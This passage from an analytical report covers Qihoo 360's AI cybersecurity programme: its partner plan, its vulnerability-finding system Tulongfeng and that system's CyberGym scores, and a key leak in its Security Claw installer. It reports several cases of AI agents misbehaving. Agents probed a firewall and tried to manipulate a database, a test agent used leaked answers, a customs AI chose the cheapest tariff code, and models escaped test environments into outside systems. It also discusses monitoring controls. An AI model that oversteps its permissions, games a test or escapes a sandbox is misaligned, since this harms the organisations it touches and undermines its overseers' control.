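Zhou's counterpart to Glasswing is the Panshi Zhidun (磐石之盾, roughly "bedrock shield") plan. Under it, 360 offers its tools first to important makers of domestic technology and to operators of critical infrastructure. The press release names ten initial members, including the processor makers Hygon and Phytium, the AI chip company Biren, the operating system developers UnionTech and Kylin, the database company Dameng, the business software company Kingdee and China Mobile's cloud service. Zhou spoke of twenty partners and said 360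 would search for flaws in critical infrastructure free of charge.

Starting with these companies makes sense if domestic software is where China is most exposed. A flaw in Kylin's operating system affects every office that runs it, and Kylin can fix the flaw for all of them. But the plan gives 360 early knowledge of unrepaired flaws in much of the country's basic technology, so members must trust 360 to keep that knowledge safe.

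The Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品*, write that 360's tool is open only to "elite" domestic partners, so other technology chiefs in China face a "double exclusion" from both the American tool and the Chinese one. Gartner advises them to monitor their weak points continuously, repair flaws faster and plan to isolate their local systems. This advice is also sound for companies in the plan, because finding a flaw does not protect a company until the flaw is repaired.

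The exclusion became a little less strict twelve days later. 360 and its partners founded a fourteen-member branch for the Yangtze Delta on 19 July, according to Ziniu News's *"磐石之盾"落地长三角，长三角AI安全共同体在WAIC成立* (2026). The members include 360, two Shanghai medical centres, the clothing company Youngor, the Chinese arm of the Bank of East Asia and the Party's internet office in the city of Tongling. 360 promised the others access to Tulongfeng. A company therefore need not make chips to join, but the branch leaves out nearly every business in a region of more than 200 million people.

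Zhou said in the interview that 360 should provide the tool only to authorised organisations, because unlimited access would let ordinary people carry out cyberattacks. The American reason for restricting Fable is similar. Yet in October, in a long conversation with the journalist Liu Xiangming, *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), he compared the leading American AI companies, which were asking for stricter rules, to a nuclear club eager for non-proliferation so that latecomers could not catch up. In both countries, a vulnerability finder is dangerous in the wrong hands, and restricting it also protects its owner's market.

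### The lobster in the company network

The conference also covered the risks of agents that have not been hacked. Zhao Zhiguo, the former ministry engineer, said that when a system can decide and act by itself, the risk extends from technical failure to "loss of control over decisions". Ma Jun's *防新型网络攻击，中国启动"磐石之盾"* (2026) reports his examples: an agent may sign a contract, make a payment or call on other systems under an employee's identity, and existing rules do not settle who is responsible if it exceeds its authority.

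Many in the audience would have had OpenClaw in mind, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. It became so popular in China in early 2026 that people spoke of the whole country "raising lobsters", after its nickname. 360 had its own version, Security Claw (安全龙虾, "Security Lobster"), which it presented as a safer way to use such an agent. Huanqiu's advance notice listed the product among the conference's exhibits. But on the opening day, Zhou told reporters that the uncertainty of a self-evolving agent was a security problem that company networks could not solve, according to Beijing News's *周鸿祎不再做"安全龙虾"了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026).

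Zhou divided agents into two types. A workflow agent follows steps that people have set and uses tools that the company has approved. An open-ended agent receives only a goal and decides how to reach it. It may download or write tools it lacks and ask for permissions it doesn't have. Zhou compared it to an employee who ignores the rules and has unlimited access. Wang Xiaojuan's *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* quotes him as saying that its risks "cannot be foreseen", because nobody knows which tools it will use, or for what.

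360 had spent half a year trying to stop such agents from deleting files and damaging computers, and concluded that it could not. Zhou later told Liu that OpenClaw agents inside 360's network had probed the firewall and tried to manipulate a database. He thought they were probably doing this to achieve some other goal. He considered such an agent more dangerous than a virus, which antivirus software can at least remove.

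360 modelled its alternative on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. It puts the agent in a separate virtual machine or a cloud "office", away from the company's internal network, and allows it only approved tools. The agent can still behave unpredictably, but this setup limits what it can reach, which is easier to check than how it will behave.

Cost would have given 360 a reason to drop the lobster design even if it had been safe. Zhou said an open-ended agent can use dozens of times as many tokens as a workflow agent, or even a hundred times as many. Looking up the weather might take more than ten million tokens, and making a set of slides a hundred million.

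The new preference is a partial retreat from 2025, when Zhou promoted L4 teams. A workflow agent ranks only at L2 on the scale he used then. The preference also fits poorly with Yitianzhen, which the press release describes as a system that plans its own tasks in a real network, judges alerts and takes action.

### The cheapest tariff code

Zhang Weizhi's example from customs work shows that an agent can also go wrong while doing the job it was given. An AI system had to choose a tariff code for goods, and it picked the one with the lowest tax. The code determines the tax, but the system should have chosen the code based on what the goods were.

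If the system's goal was a low bill, it succeeded. The importer presumably wanted a low bill too, but only using codes that accurately describe the goods. That condition is so obvious to a customs broker that a person writing the instructions may leave it out. The importer, who is responsible for the declaration, then risks back taxes and a fine.

Access controls would not stop this mistake, because the system is allowed to choose codes. A fixed workflow could stop it by having the system classify the goods without seeing any tax rates, so the rates could not influence its choice. A second program would then calculate the tax. A reviewer could also look at goods that plausibly fit several codes and check whether the system always chooses the one with the lowest tax.

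Zhou described the same pattern to Liu in October. He said AI goes out of control in three ways: bad people misuse it, it makes random errors, or it pursues a goal by any means. He thought the third was the most likely, and blamed training that rewards a model for reaching its goal. In 360's tests, an agent that came across the answers in another folder would use them instead of solving the problem. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to do harm in this way, and Zhou said a strong enough goal overrides the moral training developers add.

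He then called loss of control "certain". This is reasonable for a large number of agents. If an agent oversteps in one task out of 100,000, a company that runs a million tasks should expect about ten such cases, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. The claim does not mean that any particular agent will fail, or that the failure will be serious. Zhou made the point about severity when he said that losing control of a mouse is different from losing control of a tiger.

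### From attackers to runaway agents

The subject became more urgent in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some Chinese commentators saw an AI "awakening" and others a publicity stunt, according to *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), for which the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, invited Zhou to comment. Zhou had already rejected the idea of an awakening in Sina's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026), where he called the incident a watershed and a case of "goal-driven" loss of control, without malice but impossible to predict. By October he also suspected the American companies of exaggerating. He told Liu that they step on the accelerator while shouting for the brakes, but that the danger was real.

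On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had entered the production systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. 360 replied the next day in Huanqiu's *360升级"中国版Mythos"图龙锋，应对AI攻防新风险* (2026). Zhou called for two lines of defence, with some agents finding and repairing vulnerabilities before an attack and others detecting and stopping attacks under way. The article also reported an upgrade to Tulongfeng.

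Both lines would protect an organisation that a runaway agent attacks, but neither would have kept Claude inside its test. The test environment was accidentally connected to the public internet, so the direct remedy was for Anthropic to close that connection and monitor its model. 360's answer treats the agent as an outside attacker, which it was for the three organisations, but for Anthropic it was its own tool that had gone too far.

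According to Ziniu News's *全球公共安全合作论坛上周鸿祎发声* (2026), Zhou said in Lianyungang in September that AI was undermining traditional security by finding vulnerabilities automatically, using them to attack automatically, and breaking through the rules, permissions and boundaries that people set for it. Only the first two had been central to his June speech. He also warned that agents inside a company could pass errors to one another and overstep their limits together.

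Earlier that month in Tianjin, Zhou had asked for controls that can audit, intervene and block throughout an agent's life cycle, Yicai (2026) reported. An audit shows afterwards what an agent did and on whose authority. Intervention lets a person correct or stop the agent while it works, which is difficult if it takes hundreds of actions a minute. Blocking prevents an action from taking effect, but only if someone has foreseen it and written a rule against it. The customs system would not break most such rules, so a company would have to rely on the audit or hold declarations for human approval. Zhou again proposed using models to govern models. He told Liu that companies should give their agents AI "guards" that can observe them, halt them and shut down the environment in which they run.

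### The key in the installer

360's own agent, Security Claw, had a more ordinary security failure in March. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik downloaded the installer and found a private key inside, according to Cyber Security News's *Qihoo 360 Leaked Its Own Wildcard SSL Private Key*. A server uses a private key to prove that the matching certificate is its own, so anyone else who has the key can impersonate that server.

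The security company DomainTools confirmed that the key matched the certificate, which was valid until April 2027 and covered every address under the product's domain. In *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026), DomainTools explains that an attacker who had the key and could redirect a user's traffic might have read conversations with the assistant, stolen login details or delivered a false update. 360 obtained a new certificate with a new key on 16 March, the day of Olejnik's discovery. DomainTools did not establish whether anyone had misused the old key.

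360 called the leak an oversight in packaging the program and said it had no substantive effect on users' accounts, passwords or devices, according to gmt8press's *360 responded to the "Security lobster" private key leakage*. Coinlive reports the company's explanation that the address in the certificate pointed back to the user's own computer, so the traffic never crossed the internet. 360 also said it had asked for the certificate to be revoked, and conceded that interception had been possible in theory.

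If that account is right, the worst of DomainTools' scenarios were unlikely, because an attacker would first have had to redirect the program to a different server. The certificate is meant to protect against such redirection, but it could not do so because the installer contained the private key. The mistake had nothing to do with unpredictable AI. A routine search of the installer for private keys would have found the key before release, and the members of Panshi Zhidun have good reason to ask whether 360 now runs such a search.

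## How 360's vulnerability finder works and what tests have shown

Tulongfeng combines a large model that 360 trained for security work with groups of agents that divide up a vulnerability researcher's job. The model reads the code and works out its logic, according to Xu (2026), in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例*. The agents map the target, analyse its code, judge suspected flaws, check them and operate the tools.

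CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes the steps the agents follow. They first consider how someone might attack the program and pick out the parts most at risk. They then follow data from file to file, looking for places where the program handles it unsafely. Next, they build an isolated copy of the program and test each suspected flaw in it. Afterwards, the agents review their own performance, which 360 says improves the system.

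The test matters most, because language models often report flaws that do not exist, and a successful test shows that a flaw is real even if the reasoning behind the report was poor. Selecting the risky parts of a program saves computing but limits what the system can find. If those parts contain 80% of the program's flaws and the agents find 70% of those, the system finds 56% overall, and further checking cannot recover the other 44%.

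### One genius or a team

Zhou told the 2026 conference that the American route is to "cultivate a genius hacker", while 360's is to "organise a professional attack-and-defence team", in Quartz's translation. He was referring to Mythos as the genius, and credited it to the strongest model, the most computing power and the best chips. He conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability, without naming a measure. He said China could not wait for them to catch up and would have to make up the difference with expert knowledge, records of past flaws and good organisation.

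A simple calculation shows how they could. Suppose that finding a flaw takes five steps, and that the stronger model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the weaker one 67.5%, a quarter less. The stronger model then completes 59% of the jobs and the weaker one only 14%. If the weaker model makes three independent attempts at each step, and a reliable check picks out a correct one, it completes 84% of the jobs, though running it costs up to three times as much. But the stronger model's owner can organise a team in the same way, and would then complete 99.5%. Organisation can therefore greatly narrow the gap, but it can put the weaker model ahead only if the stronger model's owner neglects to do the same.

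In Yitianzhen, the companion defence system, agents look for threats around the clock, verify them and coordinate the response. Zhou wants it to move defence from "human-wave tactics" to "autopilot", according to Leiphone's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋* (2026). The launch reports give no error rate for Yitianzhen, or even an overall accuracy figure like the 97% Zhou quoted for the security model in 2023, so outsiders have much less evidence about it than about Tulongfeng.

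### What the totals count

By April 2026, 360 was reporting nearly 1,000 flaws found with AI's help, more than 50 of them severe, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. The total was 3,432 at the launch of Tulongfeng on 24 June. Ziniu News reported more than 10,000 in September, and by the end of October 360 was reporting over 15,000, a figure Xu repeated in November. If these are running totals, the system found about 80 flaws a day over the summer and about 100 a day in the autumn.

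Regulators had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws in June, or about 3%. CBINEWS says they confirmed all 105 as high-risk, while Leiphone says only that the national vulnerability database gave several flaws that rating. The other 3,327 may be false, trivial, duplicates or not yet examined, so the 3% is not a success rate. The reports from September to November give larger totals but no new count of confirmed flaws, so June's 105 is still the best-supported figure.

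*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how much the number of findings depends on what people count as a finding. The agents produced 759 inputs that crashed programs even after developers had repaired the flaw under study. Only 35 of these inputs still crashed the latest versions, and those crashes were caused by nine separate flaws that nobody had reported before.

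Totals from different systems are even harder to compare. A flaw in a little-used program counts as much as one that lets an attacker take over a computer through Office, and a company can raise its total by scanning more software. Anthropic's count of "thousands" for Mythos has the same weakness. SecurityWeek reported in April that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities credited Anthropic with only a few dozen. Mozilla's statement that Mythos helped it find over 270 flaws in Firefox is better evidence because Mozilla develops Firefox and has to fix them.

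360's best evidence of this kind comes from Microsoft. Zhou named three flaws that he said Microsoft had acknowledged:

- a five-year-old flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that lets a program gain more privileges than it should have
- an eight-year-old flaw in Office that lets an attacker run code from a distance
- a ten-year-old flaw in Excel

360 said its agent found the Office flaw, CVE-2026-32190, within minutes. 360 also claimed to have found a Windows kernel flaw, CVE-2026-24293, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, according to SecurityWeek. This may not be the five-year-old Windows flaw Zhou described, since CBINEWS gives no catalogue number for that one. Two teams can also find the same flaw independently. Even so, a developer's credit is better evidence of a discovery than the finder's own announcement.

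Xu also says that Tulongfeng has found flaws in AI products, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and prompted developers to confirm and fix them. The number of flaws developers confirmed would be more informative than the 15,000 figure.

### Who learns of a flaw first

Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich examined 360's claims in April for Natto Thoughts, a research group that follows Chinese cybersecurity. The claims were about the multi-agent system 360 described before launching Tulongfeng. According to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, 360 said the AI had gone from an auxiliary tool to "the core engine of vulnerability discovery", and that it sped up both finding flaws and combining them into a working attack.

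Benincasa was more cautious and thought the system did not yet match the reasoning described for Mythos. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the research without doing all of it alone. If so, people still had to connect the stages and decide what to pursue. This fits 360's own account of the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest it won, where the system contributed to only about half of the flaws the company found.

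Part of this analysis is now out of date. The total has grown fifteenfold, and in October a state institute tested Tulongfeng on every step from obtaining the code to writing the report. The comparison with Big Sleep therefore probably understates what the system can now do without human help. It is still unclear whether it reasons as well as Mythos.

Chinese rules require companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to government agencies before disclosing them publicly, and Benincasa warned that security agencies can use these reports to break into foreign systems. His concern applies however well 360's system works. A report of a flaw in Kylin's operating system gives the Chinese state early warning of a danger to its own offices, but a flaw in Microsoft Office may give it a way into computers all over the world until Microsoft issues a fix and customers install it. A faster vulnerability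 finder would supply more such openings, even if 360 also reported every flaw to the software's maker.

The 105 confirmations show that some of Tulongfeng's findings reach regulators, but not that anyone has used those findings in an attack. The American government also has an interest in early access, and in April it was moving to make a version of Mythos available to federal agencies. Benincasa argues that China's legal powers over its security companies shorten the route from discovery to attack.

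### What the state institute tested

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published the first results from its evaluation of vulnerability-finding agents in October 2026. Tulongfeng was the first product to pass, as People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported in *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026).

The evaluation has 12 requirements in four areas: the variety of software an agent can examine, the complexity of its tasks, how much it does without human help, and the accuracy of its findings. CAICT found that Tulongfeng could examine source code, finished programs, software built into devices, mobile apps, business systems and AI tools. CAICT also found that it could audit large projects written in several programming languages and that its findings were reproducible.

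This is useful evidence that the system does the whole job on many kinds of software, but a pass shows only that a product reached the required level. The newspaper doesn't report what share of flaws the system found, how often it raised false alarms, or how Mythos or any other system did on the same tasks. Being first also depends on which companies had entered. 360 said more than 500 companies had by then used Tulongfeng to test their software, so access had spread well beyond the ten initial members of Panshi Zhidun.

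### A 99.4% score on known flaws

The same month, Tulongfeng took first place on CyberGym, the tests Wang and colleagues had built for their study. 360 reported success rates of 99.27%, 99.47% and 99.40% in three runs of all 1,507 tasks, according to CNFOL's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026). That means the system failed eight to eleven tasks per run. The best combination of model and agent in the 2025 study solved 22%.

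The tasks behind this success rate involve reproducing known vulnerabilities, although the headline describes it as a rate for "finding" them (漏洞挖掘). Each task uses a real flaw that developers have already found and fixed in one of 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the old code and a description, typically 24 words long, that may give the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version. The organisers then run that input on both the old and repaired versions, and the agent passes if only the old one crashes.

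This takes skill because the agent must work out how an input travels through a program that typically has hundreds of thousands of lines. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. But the description leaves the agent with much less code to search. When Wang and colleagues withheld it, the success rate of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from about 9.4% to 3.5%.

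*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find a flaw, prove it and repair it when given only a program's code, with 90 minutes and $10 for each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proved some flaw in 67.9% of 920 tasks and went on to repair it in 65.9%, but its repair also stopped the flaw that the researchers had in mind in only 22.2%. When it was given a crashing input to start from, it repaired 87.1%. Finding a flaw was therefore harder than repairing one, and finding a particular flaw was harder still. The difficulty of finding particular flaws matters more to defenders, who need to find the ones that attackers will find, than to attackers, who may be content with any flaw.

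CyberGym scores still give some indication of how well a model finds new flaws. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 search 431 current projects without descriptions of any flaws. GPT-5, which had also scored higher on known flaws, found 22 unknown ones, and GPT-4.1 found seven. However, two models are a small sample, and a test can no longer rank systems once several of them nearly complete it. *SWE-Test* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains, so success on known flaws cannot show what share of the unknown ones a system would find.

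The tests are also narrower than 360's claims. They cover errors in how C and C++ programs use memory, which are common and dangerous, but not faulty business logic or most website flaws. In the tests, the agent always has the source code, which 360 would not normally have for Windows or Office.

### Evidence for the team approach

The other CyberGym scores support Zhou's argument about organisation more than they support his claims for Tulongfeng. LLM Stats' *CyberGym* lists Mythos Preview at 83.1%. Several Chinese teams passed that score within a few months, according to Tencent (2026), NSFOCUS, Jiang's *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (2026) and TMTPost's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%* (2026).

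| System | Reported in 2026 | Model used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Tencent | July | GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
| Fudan University | August | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.2% |
| NSFOCUS | August | GLM-5.3 | 95.0% |
| Ant Group | September | Its own, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and others | 98.5% |
| Tulongfeng | October | 360's security model | 99.4% |

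Tencent's result is the clearest example of the system around a model raising its score. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% when its maker, Zhipu, ran it with Claude Code, and 84.0% when Tencent ran the same model inside its team of agents, a gain of 15.3 points. A good system need not be expensive to run. Fudan spent less than 5,000 yuan on model use to run its agent on all 1,507 tasks, or little more than three yuan per task.

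The differences at the top of the table mean little. Tulongfeng leads Ant Group by about 14 tasks. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks. In 110 of these, the description and the repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. They also examined the inputs from a run in which GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks. When they counted only the inputs they could match to the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%, a loss of 99 tasks. Another language model made many of these judgments, so the exact number may be off, but the loss is about seven times Tulongfeng's lead.

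A system that fails at most eleven tasks must have passed at least 327 of the 338 inconsistent ones. Some of those passes may come from triggering the wrong flaw, and only examining 360's inputs could show how many. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that such defects create a practical ceiling below 100%, and that scores near that ceiling are no longer informative.

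### Equal to Mythos, or better?

At the launch, Zhou said that Tulongfeng matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and surpassed it in certain respects. CBINEWS dropped the qualification in its headline, which had him saying that Tulongfeng surpassed Mythos. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* (2026) noted at the time that no independent tests supported his claims. It also quoted an estimate by Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu, that a Chinese model of Mythos's class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. Both men could be right, because Tang was speaking of models and Zhou was describing a whole system.

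Since October, 360's claim to surpass Mythos has had support on one measure, reproducing known memory flaws from a description. But that comparison is between a specialised system in October and a general model that Anthropic previewed in April.

The claim that Tulongfeng equals Mythos is broader and has less support. Microsoft's acknowledgements and the CAICT evaluation show that Tulongfeng can find serious new flaws, but not that it finds as many as Mythos would in the same software. A fair test would run both systems on the same current programs with the same budget, and have the developers count the separate, severe flaws each one found. Both companies restrict access to their tools, so few outsiders could run such a test.
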